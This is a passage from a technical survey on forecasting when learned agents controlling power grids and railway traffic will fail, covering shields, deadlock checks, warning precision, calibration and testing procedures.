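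The sample outputs elsewhere in the documentation have the inequality the right way round, so the error may be only in this example, not in the program. Still, a fluent sentence can easily misstate a rule, and an operator has no way to notice. Developers can catch such errors automatically with a test program. The example rule has four true-or-false conditions, so the program can check that the rule and the sentence give the same result for all 16 combinations.

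Even a correct translation would not prove that the rule describes the agent, because the rule approximates a classifier, and one of the classifier's main inputs comes from a copy of an expert agent. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, who evaluated explanations that language models wrote about reinforcement-learning agents, stress that an explanation must faithfully represent the agent's behaviour. A rule that matches the classifier in 95% of cases could still give the wrong reason for a warning.

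Readable rules do have one clear advantage in that an expert can question them. Both routes in the example require generation uncertainty to be low, so the rule can never warn of a failure when wind and solar output are especially hard to predict, which is when an operator might most want a warning. The condition may reflect a real pattern, such as failures in the evening when solar output is reliably zero, or it may be an accident of the training data. An engineer can see the condition and investigate it, which would be much harder with a model made of hundreds of decision trees.

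### The live test and the missing accuracy figures

The software includes a live test in which the agent runs a simulated grid while the rules monitor several lines. When a rule for one of these lines predicts a failure, the program simulates losing that line and shows a warning only if the simulated grid also fails. In the sample output, warnings for one line appear at steps 247 and 251, and the agent fails at step 259. These warnings come 60 and 40 minutes before the failure, so both would allow the 35 minutes of study that the 2021 competition assumed.

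The simulation can remove false alarms, but it cannot warn of dangers that the rule missed. For example, a rule might give 50 warnings when 20 real dangers occur, with 15 of the warnings (30%) being right. If the simulation confirms 14 of the correct warnings and five of the false ones, the operator receives 19 warnings, of which 74% are right. But the operator receives no warning of six dangers, compared with five when using the rule alone.

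If the program can simulate the loss of a line whenever a rule gives a warning, it could also simulate the loss of every monitored line at every step, without the rule. The rule is worth having only if it saves significant computing time or provides a useful explanation. The test does not show whether it does. The test also hides unconfirmed warnings, so it does not show how often the rule is wrong.

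The sample test also mixes two kinds of prediction. Each warning predicts what will happen if a particular line trips, but the final summary counts the warning as a success if the agent fails within the next 12 steps for any reason. The sample run did not use the optional line attacks, so that line may never have tripped. A fair test would either disconnect the line after the warning or count only failures that follow its loss.

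The documentation contains no accuracy figures for the uncertainty estimates, the classifier or the rules. As of May 2026, the CORDIS list of the AI4REALNET project's publications included the study by Lehna and colleagues but no paper on this newer software.

Version 1.0 of the trained agent and models is available to download. In slides from February 2026, Bessa announced new releases of the project's components for March 2026, September 2026 and March 2027, and a plan to integrate the components on a computer at RTE in April 2026. No published results from either 2026 release show how accurate the failure forecasts are.

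### Blocking an action at the last moment

A different safeguard, called shielding, checks each action immediately before the agent carries it out. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) describes a shield that simulates the proposed action one step ahead. If any line loading would exceed 0.98, the shield blocks the action and the agent does nothing.

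In tests on the 14-substation grid with a forced line outage, a basic agent survived for an average of 50 steps without the shield and 158 with it. A more elaborate two-level agent, also with the shield, survived all 200. The shield blocked an average of 23.6 actions per run for the basic agent, or about one every half hour, but only 0.25 for the two-level agent.

These results are weak evidence. A run of 200 steps lasts less than 17 hours, compared with a week in the competitions. On the larger test grid, every version of the agent survived to the end, including those without a shield, so that test cannot show that the shield prevented any failure. The agents could only disconnect single lines or do nothing, which is far fewer options than most grid agents have. The paper still contains a note about replacing placeholder figures.

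A more basic limit is that shielding prevents an agent from making things worse but does not help when the grid is already heading for collapse. The idle agent in the study by Lehna and colleagues never took a harmful action, yet the grid still collapsed in almost every run. A shield that checks one step ahead can also approve an action that causes no overload now but leaves the grid unable to cope an hour later.

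The main difference for the operator is how much warning they get. A shield reacts when the agent proposes a bad action, so the operator learns of the problem at most one step before the action would take effect. Zhang's handover has the same drawback because it depends on the action the agent is currently proposing. The handover works because an optimiser can take over at once, but a person would need time to understand the situation.

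Developers can still use a shield and a failure predictor together. If the shield keeps blocking an agent's actions, the agent is probably running out of good ones, so the number of recent blocks could be a useful input for the predictor. Developers would have to train the predictor on runs with the shield on, because the shield changes which failures occur.

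## Predicting failure in railway traffic management

The interlocking, the equipment that controls switches and signals, prevents an agent from setting conflicting routes. The failures to predict are therefore trains that can no longer reach their destinations and delays that grow beyond what the timetable can absorb.

### How railway failures differ from grid failures

Most of the grid agents described so far control a whole grid. In Flatland, each train is usually its own agent, with a limited view of the others. Castagna and colleagues give each agent a projection of where nearby trains will go, but note that this projection can be wrong because those trains act independently. An agent can therefore make a move that is sensible given what it observes and still help cause a deadlock. A predictor that examines one train at a time would also miss such cases.

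Railway failures also develop differently over time. Delay spreads gradually as one late train holds up the next, so the agent may not fail at any single moment. In a deadlock, the agent does fail at a particular moment, which can come long before any train stops. The decisive choice is often whether a train should depart. Each train departs only once, so the agent gets little practice at this decision. Castagna and colleagues found that departures made up fewer than 15% of an agent's forward moves.

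### A deadlock that begins while both trains are moving

Suppose a 12 km single track connects two passing loops, West and East. An eastbound train starts at West and a westbound train at East. Both travel at 1 km a minute (60 km/h), and neither can reverse, as in Flatland.

| Time | Eastbound train | Westbound train | Can both still arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | West loop | East loop | Yes, if one waits |
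| 10:02 | Kilometre 2 | East loop | Yes, if the westbound train waits |
| 10:03 | Kilometre 3 | Kilometre 12 | No |
| 10:05 | Kilometre 5 | Kilometre 10 | No |
| 10:07 | Kilometre 7 | Kilometre 8 | No, both have stopped |

Deadlock is certain from 10:03, but both trains keep running at full speed for another four minutes. A warning at 10:03 would come before the trains stop but too late to prevent the deadlock. Lead time on a railway should therefore be the time between the warning and the last decision that could still change the outcome, which in this case is the westbound train's departure.

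A reachability check can find the hopeless situations by working backwards. It divides the single track into 12 one-kilometre cells and considers every pair of positions the two trains could occupy. It first marks the pair in which both trains have arrived, then repeatedly marks every pair from which some combination of moving and waiting leads to a marked pair, until it finds no more.

From their starting loops, the trains can get into 118 different pairs of positions. The check identifies 52 of these as recoverable, all with at least one train in a loop. The other 66, with both trains on the single track, are unrecoverable. The trains are already face to face in only 11 of these 66, so a program that waits for trains to stop would miss the other 55.

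The check shows whether the trains can still avoid a deadlock, but not whether the agent will avoid it. At 10:02 both trains can still arrive, but they won't if the agent is about to send the westbound train out. To predict the agent's failure, a program has to simulate the agent's next choices and check whether they lead to a deadlock. Simulating several minutes ahead would give the dispatcher more notice, as long as the other trains behave as simulated.

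On a real line, the interlocking would normally hold the westbound train at East while the eastbound train was on the single track. A deadlock could still form in the loops. If each loop has two tracks, and eastbound trains fill both at West while westbound trains fill both at East, no train can leave because there is no free track at the other end. The dispatcher has to act before the last free track is filled.

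The predictor must look far enough ahead to cover the last usable passing place. Zieger and Richta write that planning 20 minutes ahead is often enough for Deutsche Bahn's dispatching assistant, because too much can change after that. Single-track lines with passing stations far apart require planning further ahead.

### How often current agents fail on Flatland

Conventional planning did better than learning in the 2020 Flatland competition. *Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Watson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the winning planner brought 98.6% of trains to their destinations, while the best learned program by overall score brought 78.5%. Another learned program reached 88.1%, but it attempted only 229 test environments, against 336, and later environments were harder.

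The May 2026 study by Castagna and colleagues presents a newer agent, Maze-Flatland, which uses one learned policy to decide when trains depart and another to route them. The researchers ran it 50 times at each of five traffic levels. They compared it with an earlier learned agent and three conventional methods: a greedy rule that sends each train the shortest way, a planner that routes trains one at a time in order of priority, and a rule-based method for avoiding deadlocks. The paper plots most of the rates without printing the figures, but its text gives these results:

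| Trains | Arrivals | Deadlocks and cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Similar for all methods except the greedy rule; highest for the planner | Planner cancels no trains, but some deadlock |
| 10 | Same pattern as with 7 trains | Planner cancels fewer than 5% |
| 20 and 50 | Highest for Maze-Flatland | Maze-Flatland keeps deadlocks below 5% |
| 80 | About half of trains with Maze-Flatland, the highest of any method | Maze-Flatland deadlocks at most about four trains per run |

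The decline at higher levels comes from crowding, not from more breakdowns. Castagna and colleagues lowered each train's breakdown probability as they added trains, from 1 in 540 per step with seven trains to 1 in 7,200 with 80. Across all trains, that is about one breakdown every 80 to 90 steps at every level.

With 80 trains, about 40 fail to arrive, but at most about four of those are in a deadlock. Many of the others never depart because the agent holds them back until too little time remains. A perfect deadlock predictor would therefore miss roughly nine in ten of the trains that fail to arrive. It could warn a dispatcher about a blocked line, but the dispatcher could not rely on it to tell passengers whether their train will run.

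The planner's deadlocks are surprising because, according to Laurent and colleagues, the 2020 winner included a rule that keeps trains in their planned order at every location after a breakdown, which guarantees that all of them eventually arrive. Castagna and colleagues took their planner from the same team but describe only its one-at-a-time route planning, so their version may have lacked this rule. They attribute its weaker results to running all trains at the same speed, which put about 64 trains on the network at once at the busiest level, compared with 46 when speeds varied.

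Agents can do much worse on a network they did not train on. *Mitigating the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma in Adaptive Train Scheduling* (Jaziri, Künzel and Ramesh, 2024) tested several learning methods on a fixed layout that imitates a realistic railway, without letting the agents adapt to it first. Between 4% and 28% of trains arrived, depending on the method and the training programme.

### Contracts that rule out deadlock

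Developers can also prevent deadlocks instead of predicting them. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, June 2026) presents a shield for several agents that act at once. Like the grid shield described above, it blocks unsafe moves, but each agent's shield can rely on guarantees from the others.

The two trains in the example show why promises help. Either train can safely enter the single track only if the other waits. If neither is guaranteed to wait, a cautious shield has to hold both in their loops, which avoids deadlock but keeps both trains from moving. If the westbound train promises to wait, the eastbound train can go.

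A set of such promises, one for each agent, is called a contract. Before the agents use a contract, a program certifies it by checking two conditions:

1. If every agent keeps its promise, no train ever deadlocks.
2. From the starting state, the shields can always leave each agent at least one permitted move, and no combination of permitted moves leads to a state where this stops being true.

To check the second condition, the program starts with all states in which no agent has broken a promise. It removes every state from which the shields cannot keep the agents inside the remaining set, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. If the starting state remains, the condition holds. Adalat and colleagues prove that agents which then make only permitted moves will never deadlock, even if they do not communicate during the run.

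The guarantee rules out deadlock but does not ensure that trains arrive, and it holds only if the model includes everything that can happen after each move. The Flatland test was very small, with two trains meeting on a single track in a grid of 7 by 3 cells, no breakdowns and a limit of 12 steps. The program considered 4,097 contracts and certified 337.

Larger networks are much harder to certify, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of trains. If each train can be in 14 positions, as in the example above, two trains have 196 joint states and 80 trains have more than 10^91. Adalat and colleagues leave open how to find good contracts without trying many candidates.

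A program could also use the contracts to warn the dispatcher when a closed track or a broken-down train puts the network in a state that no certified contract covers. The guarantee would then no longer apply, though the agent might still succeed. Adalat and colleagues did not test this use.

### Signals for a railway warning

A railway failure predictor could use four kinds of signal, but researchers have tested only the first on learned agents, and they have not tested it as a way to warn people.

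| Signal | Problem it could reveal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock checks | A move after which some trains cannot arrive | Learned agents on Flatland, to restrict or train them |
| Delay forecasts with intervals | Delay that will exceed a limit | Trains and timetables only |
| Disagreement between agents | Trains acting on incompatible plans | No published test as a failure signal |
| Unfamiliar disruption | Conditions outside the agent's training | Confidence estimates for delay forecasts only |

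**Delay forecasts** suit gradual failures. A dispatcher could receive a warning when the upper end of a train's forecast interval passes a limit, such as 15 minutes late. Conformal prediction, described above for line loadings, can supply the interval. *A Framework for Operational Performance and Reliability in Freight Rail Arrival Time* (Illich, 2026) tested it on artificial data and on Finnish freight trains. The intervals were useful but fairly wide, and they adjusted only partly to conditions at the time. On the Finnish data, the forecasts were only slightly better than predicting the typical past delay on each route. *Reliable Train Delay Forecasting with Conformal Prediction* (2026) also applies the technique to train delays.

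Intervals without this kind of calibration can be too narrow. *Simulation-Driven Railway Delay Prediction* (2025) trains a model to imitate how train delays develop, runs it many times, and calculates the interval from the spread of results. Its 80% intervals contained the true delay only about 70% of the time. If the misses are split equally above and below the interval, about 15% of trains arrive later than the upper limit instead of the expected 10%.

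None of these forecasters is guaranteed to work when an agent manages the traffic. Their data come from railways managed by people, and Illich lists dispatching decisions among the important information the forecasts lack. An agent would make different decisions, so past forecast errors may no longer indicate the size of future ones. Developers would have to recalibrate the intervals on runs managed by the agent. Delay forecasts can also miss deadlocks. At 10:05 in the example, neither train is late, so a forecast based on current delays would give no warning.

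Disagreement between agents could reveal trouble earlier. If the eastbound train's agent projects that the westbound train will wait at East, but the westbound train is about to leave, their plans conflict before either train is in danger. Flatland agents already exchange much of the information needed to detect this. The best learned program of 2020 let neighbouring trains exchange messages, and Castagna and colleagues let a train use the observations of the first train it will meet. A developer could record how often the projections differ from what the trains then do, and test whether they differ more often before a deadlock. Some disagreements would be harmless, for example when either of two trains could go first.

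Unfamiliar disruption can help predict failure because agents learn from a limited range of breakdowns and networks. In the 2020 competition, each breakdown lasted between 20 and 50 steps, so an agent trained under these rules has never dealt with a track that stays closed all day. The best learned program was trained on fairly small networks, and its developers warned that it might do worse on larger ones. Even comparing the number of active trains with the range seen in training could therefore be informative.

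*Quantifying the dynamic predictability of train delay with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2024) presents a more advanced way to measure confidence in delay forecasts. Its neural networks estimate their own confidence, partly by randomly switching off connections, a method Zhang used for a power grid. Zhang found that low confidence coincided with poor decisions by the agent. The railway study covers only delay forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of a dispatching agent.

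### The closest railway counterparts

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a direct railway counterpart to the grid failure predictors, that is, a program that estimates whether a learned railway agent will fail and warns a dispatcher in advance.

The closest work to a system that warns railway operators of agent failures is part of the best learned program in the 2020 Flatland competition. Its developers first trained the agents, then trained a classifier to predict each train's chance of reaching its destination, which makes the classifier a failure predictor for learned agents. A train could depart only if its predicted chance was above a threshold, which started at 0.92 and gradually fell. The program used these predictions only to limit traffic, but a dispatcher could in principle receive them as warnings.

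Laurent and colleagues evaluate the program by its score and the share of trains that arrived, so the accuracy of the classifier's probabilities is unclear. These probabilities are also hard to check during operation, because nobody can observe whether a delayed train would have arrived if the program had let it leave earlier. The classifier learned from runs in which trains departed freely, whereas the program reduces congestion by holding trains back. The classifier's estimates of the chance of arrival may therefore have been too low once the program used them.

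One of the comparison methods that Adalat and colleagues tested also predicts failure. A small neural network estimates whether the agents will break the safety rule (in Flatland, reach a deadlock) within the next 20 steps. The method uses this estimate to improve the agents during training, by penalising them when the predicted risk is high, and does not alert anyone. Because the Flatland runs last at most 12 steps, the estimate covers the whole remaining run and does not indicate when the deadlock will happen.

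The AI4REALNET project has not produced a failure predictor for railways. In its February 2026 slides, Bessa lists failure prediction among the alarm functions of a platform built around Grid2Op, a power-grid simulator. The slides' railway example, a route planner that learns to imitate optimal solutions, is outside that platform. CORDIS reports that the project has developed learned agents for power grids and railways, and an evaluation plan with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, including simulated failures and cyberattacks. These tests could supply the failed runs that a railway predictor needs.

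SBB researchers co-wrote the Maze-Flatland study, which aims to improve agents rather than predict when they will fail. Deutsche Bahn's *ADA-PMB & KI Dispo* (2024) describes KI Dispo, a program that combines reinforcement learning with simulation to suggest measures to train companies' dispatchers. No failure predictor for KI Dispo appears to be public.

Deutsche Bahn's other assistant, ADA-PMB, withholds plans that miss its 10% quality limit. Zieger and Richta suggest an example target of at least 90% of calculations meeting this limit at peak times. An assistant that only just met the target would give dispatchers no recommendation in one out of ten calculations at their busiest times. A predictor could learn to forecast these cases from the number of trains and conflicts. But ADA-PMB is an optimiser, so such a predictor would not show how well the method works for a learned agent.

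### What carries over from the grid

The basic procedure for building a grid predictor also works for railways, with random train breakdowns in place of line attacks. Developers of the predictor would need to keep data that agent developers may throw away. Castagna and colleagues, for example, excluded trains that failed to arrive when they prepared their training data. This is reasonable for teaching an agent good decisions, but a failure predictor has to learn from those trains.

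Conditional prediction can also be applied to railways. The grid software simulates the loss of each important line, and a railway version could stop each train in turn and let the agent respond. The dispatcher could then learn, for example, that the agent can handle the breakdown of any single train except the freight train now approaching the single track. With 80 trains, this takes 80 simulations each time, and more if the length of the breakdown matters. Developers could check whether the agent was at fault by restarting runs, as they can for grids, but with one train held back.

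A railway predictor needs different inputs from the grid classifier. Many of the grid classifier's most useful inputs recorded how long individual lines had been overloaded. Railways have no equally simple danger signal, since the trains in the example run normally until they meet. The inputs must instead show which trains will need the same track, in what order, and where they can still pass. Castagna and colleagues already calculate part of this for departure decisions by counting the cells that a waiting train's possible routes share with the routes of active trains. Because the number of trains varies, a graph network would probably suit the task better than a model that takes a fixed list of inputs.

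The training labels also need to be counted back from a different moment. Lehna and colleagues labelled grid states by how many minutes remained before the collapse. If a railway developer did the same in the example, the state three minutes before the trains stop would be labelled positive, although the deadlock was already certain by then. A classifier could score well on such states by recognising trains that are already trapped. Developers should instead use a reachability check to find the last state from which the trains could still arrive, and count back from there.

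The effects of a disruption are also harder to simulate on a railway than on a power grid. Physical laws determine how current spreads over the remaining lines after one trips, whereas the result of a train breakdown depends on what every other train does and, on a real railway, also on drivers, dispatchers and signal setters. Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared decision-making in the three sectors that AI4REALNET covers (power grids, railways and air traffic) and found that railways and air traffic were the most similar. Railway developers may therefore learn as much from methods for predicting conflicts between aircraft as from the grid predictors.

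## Testing whether the predictions can be relied on

To test a failure predictor, developers run the agent through scenarios not used in training and compare the warnings with what happens. The share of correct predictions is a poor summary of the result, because if a failure is near at only one step in a thousand, a predictor that never warns is right 99.9% of the time. An operator needs to know how many failures the predictor warns of, how early it warns, and how many of its warnings are false.

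### The test procedure

Before the test, the developer fixes the definition of failure, the period the predictor covers and the risk level at which it warns. The developer then splits the data by scenario, keeping all runs of the same week in the same set. Lehna and colleagues used 152,234 states for training, 18,881 for validation and 18,448 for testing.

The next step is to score the predictor by event as well as by time step. Suppose there are ten failures, and the five time steps before each one count as positive. One predictor warns at all five steps before six of the failures but gives no warning of the other four. Another warns at three of the five steps before every failure. Both detect 60% of the positive steps, but an operator using the first would get no warning of four failures.

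The developer then plots detection against lead time. Detection at a given lead time is the share of failures that had a warning at least that far ahead. Suppose that nine of ten failures had warnings, the earliest of which came 50, 45, 40, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 minutes ahead, and the tenth had none. Detection is 90% at five minutes, 70% at 15 minutes and 30% at the 35 minutes assumed in the 2021 competition.

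A single average hides this decline. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots, calculates detection time only for the failures that its method detects, so a method can look faster because it misses the difficult cases.

The curve means little without the number of false warnings, because a predictor that warned constantly would detect every failure at every lead time. Developers should give this number per shift, since a false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low but produces about one false warning per eight-hour shift of 96 steps. They should also check whether the predicted risks match how often failures occur (calibration).

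Finally, the developer compares the predictor with a simple rule, such as warning whenever any line loading exceeds a threshold. The developer adjusts the threshold until the rule gives as many false warnings per shift as the predictor, then compares the two curves. If the curves are about the same, the operator is better off with the rule, which is easier to understand and doesn't need retraining.

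### Why most warnings are false when failures are rare

Suppose one week in three ends in a grid failure and the last five steps before each failure count as positive. A week has 2,016 steps, so about 0.08% of steps are positive (5 / (3 × 2,016)). Suppose also that the predictor correctly classifies 87% of positive steps and 87% of safe ones.

The second assumption is only for illustration. The 87% that Lehna and colleagues report is an overall accuracy, not the rate for each kind of state.

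Precision, the share of warnings followed by a failure, depends on the base rate π, the share *s* of positive steps that the predictor detects, and the share *f* of safe steps at which it warns:

precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

With s = 0.87, f = 0.13 and π = 0.00083, precision is about 0.6%. The predictor gives about 37 false warnings a day, or 12 in an eight-hour shift. A predictor with the rates estimated earlier for Lehna and colleagues' model (80% detection and 6% false alarms) would still give 17 false warnings a day, with a precision of 1.1%.

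An operator would experience warnings at consecutive steps as a single event. If false warnings come in runs of six steps, or half an hour, counting each run as one warning reduces 37 false warnings a day to about six. But the five correct warnings before a failure also become one, so precision hardly changes.

Raising the threshold helps more. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical higher threshold, at which the predictor detects 60% of failures and warns at 0.5% of safe steps, again in runs of six.

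| Method | Detected | False warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step counted separately | 87% of steps | 37 a day | 0.6% |
| Consecutive warnings grouped | 87% of failures | 6 a day | 0.7% |
| Grouped, with a higher threshold | 60% of failures | 1 every four days | 11% |

The operator now gets a manageable number of warnings but no warning for 40% of failures. A real predictor can make this trade-off only if it separates positive steps from safe ones well enough. For half its warnings to be correct while it still detects 87% of positive steps, it could warn at only about one in 1,400 safe steps.

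Developers can also raise the base rate by running the predictor only when the grid is under strain. If 10% of steps have a line loading above 0.9, and these include all the steps before failures, the base rate among them is ten times higher. If the predictor still classifies 87% of both the safe steps and the steps before failures correctly, precision rises to about 5% and false warnings fall to fewer than four a day. But the predictor might do worse on these steps, because the safe ones look more like the dangerous ones. It would also give no warning before a sudden collapse from a lightly loaded state.

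### Checking the predicted probabilities

A predictor is calibrated if, for example, failures follow about 20% of its predictions of a 20% risk. A model trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states will greatly overestimate the risk in operation, where almost every state is safe.

If the safe training states are a random sample of all safe states, developers can correct the estimate using odds, the probability of failure divided by the probability of survival:

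odds in operation = odds from the model × π / (1 − π)

An output of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.00083 gives a real risk of about 0.7%. The model would have to output 99.9% before failure was as likely as survival. Lehna and colleagues took their safe states from moments when the grid was heavily loaded, so their model would need a different correction, and their published figures are not enough to calculate it.

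To check the corrected probabilities, developers run the agent through complete test weeks, group the predictions by predicted risk, and count how many in each group were followed by a failure. Among 100 independent predictions of 20%, about 12 to 28 failures would be consistent with good calibration. Predictions made five minutes apart are nearly identical, so a hundred from one evening are much weaker evidence than a hundred from different weeks.

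A well-calibrated predictor can still be useless. In the example, a program that gave a risk of 0.08% at every step would be perfectly calibrated but would never identify a dangerous moment.

### How many cases support a claim

A predictor that detects every failure in a test may still miss others later. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of detecting all *n* failures in the test is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is known as the rule of three.

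| Failures tested, all detected | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about warning systems for drivers and robots. Detecting all 30 dangerous situations in a test does not prove that a system misses fewer than 5%. To support a claim of 5%, the developer would need about 60 dangerous situations with no misses. A single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of dangerous situations tested, so the developer would then need about 95.

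The rule also applies to periods without failure. After 300 failure-free weeks, or almost six years, a grid company could claim only that the agent fails in less than 1% of weeks, which still allows a failure every two years. Real operation also produces too few failures to test a predictor. The best agent on the 14-substation grid would collapse about once every two to three years, so collecting 60 failures would take 120 to 180 years.

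Some kinds of failure are rare even in simulation. Lehna and colleagues' test set contains states from roughly 3,000 failures. If it has the same mix as their data overall, only about 30 belong to the smallest cluster, in which generation had risen sharply. A model that recognised all 30 could still miss 10% of such failures. Repeated runs of one week or repeated attacks on one line also provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases, which the rule assumes.

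Developers can create rare situations deliberately to test the predictions. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends testing power-system agents against rare grid events and against failures of the solver, the program that calculates power flows or optimal plans. To test a failure predictor, developers could also simulate double line outages, missing measurements and storms until they have several hundred failures of each type.

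Such stress scenarios measure how well the predictor detects each type of failure, but not how often each type occurs. Suppose 2% of failures follow double outages, and the predictor misses half of these and 10% of the rest. The overall miss rate is 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 50% = 10.8%. A test set with equal numbers of both types would give 30%. Developers should therefore weight the results by realistic frequencies and count false warnings in ordinary weeks.

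### Robustness, resilience and the AI4REALNET protocol

A stress scenario can also corrupt the data the agent receives and leave the simulated grid unchanged, so that any loss of performance comes from how the agent responds to bad data. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, built three "perturbation agents" that do this to congestion-management agents.

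They measure robustness by how much the agent's behaviour and reward change under the disturbance, and resilience by how well its performance recovers. An agent whose reward falls by 10% and stays there for an hour is more robust than one whose reward falls by 40%, but the second is more resilient if it recovers within ten minutes. This difference matters for warnings because an operator may not need to take over from an agent that will soon recover.

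Tjhay and colleagues tested their measures on a 14-substation grid over 35 episodes. That many episodes can demonstrate the method but are too few to establish that an agent is safe. By the rule of three, an agent that survived all 35 could still fail in up to about 9% of similar episodes.

Developers could also use perturbation agents to test a failure predictor, by checking whether the predicted risk rises when the perturbed agent's performance falls. The predictor should receive the same corrupted data as the perturbed agent, as it would in a control room. A false measurement that hides an overload from that agent may also hide it from the predictor.

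The AI4REALNET project's evaluation protocol has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios, and it also uses perturbation agents. According to CORDIS, the protocol covers reliability, adaptability and efficiency, and operators' workload, trust and experience of using the software. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns.

As of May 2026, the CORDIS list of the project's results describes the protocol but contains no results from either campaign, and none appear to be public elsewhere. The protocol alone does not show how well the project's failure predictor performs. *AI4REALNET LFE TAC* (Bessa, 2026) mentions collaboration with AI-EFFECT, a testing facility, among the ways to continue the work.

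### When the simulator and the real network differ

A simulator needs the electrical properties of every line, and a grid company's records of these can be wrong. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids* (Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues, 2026) tested how such errors affect a detector and a learned controller. The test used the layout of a real German low-voltage grid with simulated future demand, and only 10% of the grid's connection points were observable.

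The detector is a random forest that checks whether the grid is violating a voltage or loading limit. If it detects a violation, the controller reduces generation or demand. The detector identifies present violations and does not predict an agent's failure, but the test shows how a warning model can degrade.

In one test, Hoppe and colleagues added noise to the measurements. In another, they trained both models on an inaccurate copy of the grid, then tested them on the accurate version. Each line property in the inaccurate copy was off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5%.

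| Conditions | Missed violations | False alarms | Reduction in total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate data and grid model | 0.3% | 0.2% | 98.9% |
| Measurement noise | 1.2% | 1.4% | 98.8% |
| Inaccurate grid model | 9.2% | 0.1% | 79.6% |

Noise hardly affected the controller, but the inaccurate grid model made the detector miss about 30 times as many violations as before. False alarms fell at the same time, so a company that monitored only false alarms would have thought the detector had improved. Hoppe and colleagues suggest that the errors made the lowest voltages in the model too high, so both models underestimated the problem. Other errors could have the opposite effect.

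Most of the misclassified cases were close to the limit, so many of the missed violations were small. But the reported miss rates may be too low. They imply about 1,300 violations in the test set, while another table in the paper lists 726 cases with violations before any control. If 726 is the right total, the detector missed 16% under the inaccurate model. Hoppe and colleagues also split their data by quarter-hour instead of by day, so very similar states could appear in both the training and test sets.

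Replaying recorded data reduces the dependence on simulated inputs. Developers start the simulator from a recorded grid state, feed in the demand, weather and outages that were recorded next, and let the agent act. The measurements then contain real errors and gaps. The grid's response is still simulated, because the recording shows only what happened after the operators' own actions.

Developers should calibrate a predictor on the agent's own runs, not only on periods when people controlled the grid. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes failure detectors that were calibrated on a robot's training demonstrations and mistook its successful runs for failures, because the robot reached states unlike those in the demonstrations. For calibration, the researchers collected 50 of the robot's own successful runs for each simulated task. A topology agent could cause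 similar false alarms by splitting substations that operators normally leave alone.

In shadow running, the agent and the predictor receive live measurements, but the agent's actions have no effect and the operators do not see the warnings. After a few months, the company knows how many warnings each shift would have received. It learns much less about missed failures, because the operators are controlling the grid instead of the agent. To find these failures, developers have to simulate what the agent would have done next whenever the predictor gave no warning.

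*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes a similar progression for software that manages computer networks. Proposed changes first go only to a simulator or a replay, then to a controlled but active test system, and finally to limited live operation where people can reverse them. A grid company could follow the same order, starting live operation in a small region where operators have time to undo a bad switching action.

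### When developers retrain the agent

When the agent is updated, the predictor's training data and test results go out of date. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the agent fixed. *SAFECAST* (2026), a study of failure detection for robots, leaves the robot's policy unchanged while training, calibrating and testing the detector. A grid company, however, will want to keep improving its agent.

Improving the agent also lowers precision, as it did for the simple alarm rule in the 2021 tests. If a better agent fails in one week in thirty instead of one in three, and the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, the 11% precision in the last row of the base-rate table falls to about 1%.

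*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) measures a similar problem in language models. It tests classifiers that use a model's internal activity, some of which became less accurate after developers updated the model. Retraining them restored a median of 98% of the lost performance in 42 cases. Retraining a grid predictor, however, requires collecting new failed runs. If the new agent fails a tenth as often, developers need about ten times as many simulated weeks to collect the same number.

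Developers should retest the predictor after every change to the agent, including changes to its list of actions or the loading at which it activates. They should also retest it when a power line is added or the simulator changes. They can keep a fixed set of scenarios and random seeds, run the old and new agents through them, and compare detection, lead time and false warnings. Each retest also needs some new scenarios, because repeated adjustment to a fixed set will eventually make the results look too good.

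*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* also tries to predict, before any retest, which monitors an update will damage. Its result is the difference in performance between its best learned predictor and the best of eight simple ones, just as a grid predictor can be judged against a line-loading rule. Such forecasts could help a company with many predictors decide which to retest first, but a company with one agent and one predictor can simply retest that predictor.

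### When a warning prevents the failure

If an operator acts on a correct warning and prevents the failure, the records show a warning with no failure after it, which a naive count treats as a false alarm. Suppose 12 failures would have occurred in a year without intervention. The predictor gives 20 warnings, 10 of them correct, and operators prevent eight of those 10 failures. The naive count would then show 18 false alarms, although only 10 of the warnings were wrong.

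| | True performance | According to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 10 of 20 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Failures with a warning | 10 of 12 (83%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The predictor looks worse the more failures the operators prevent. Retraining it on these records would make it worse, because the states before the eight prevented failures would be labeled "safe". The predictor would learn to stop warning about the situations in which its warnings had worked.

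Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a situation as unsafe if it would lead to danger "in the absence of corrective action". To apply this definition to a grid, the software has to save the full state at every warning and record what the operator did. Developers can then restart the simulation from the saved state and let the agent continue without the operator's help. If the simulated grid fails, the warning was correct.

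The result is only as reliable as the simulator, and outages that the operator's own actions caused or prevented should not carry over into the new run. Shadow running gives cleaner records because no one acts on the warnings, but it must happen before the predictor enters service. Once it is in service, a company could withhold some warnings at random in simulator training exercises, because doing so on a live grid would mean deliberately leaving operators unwarned.

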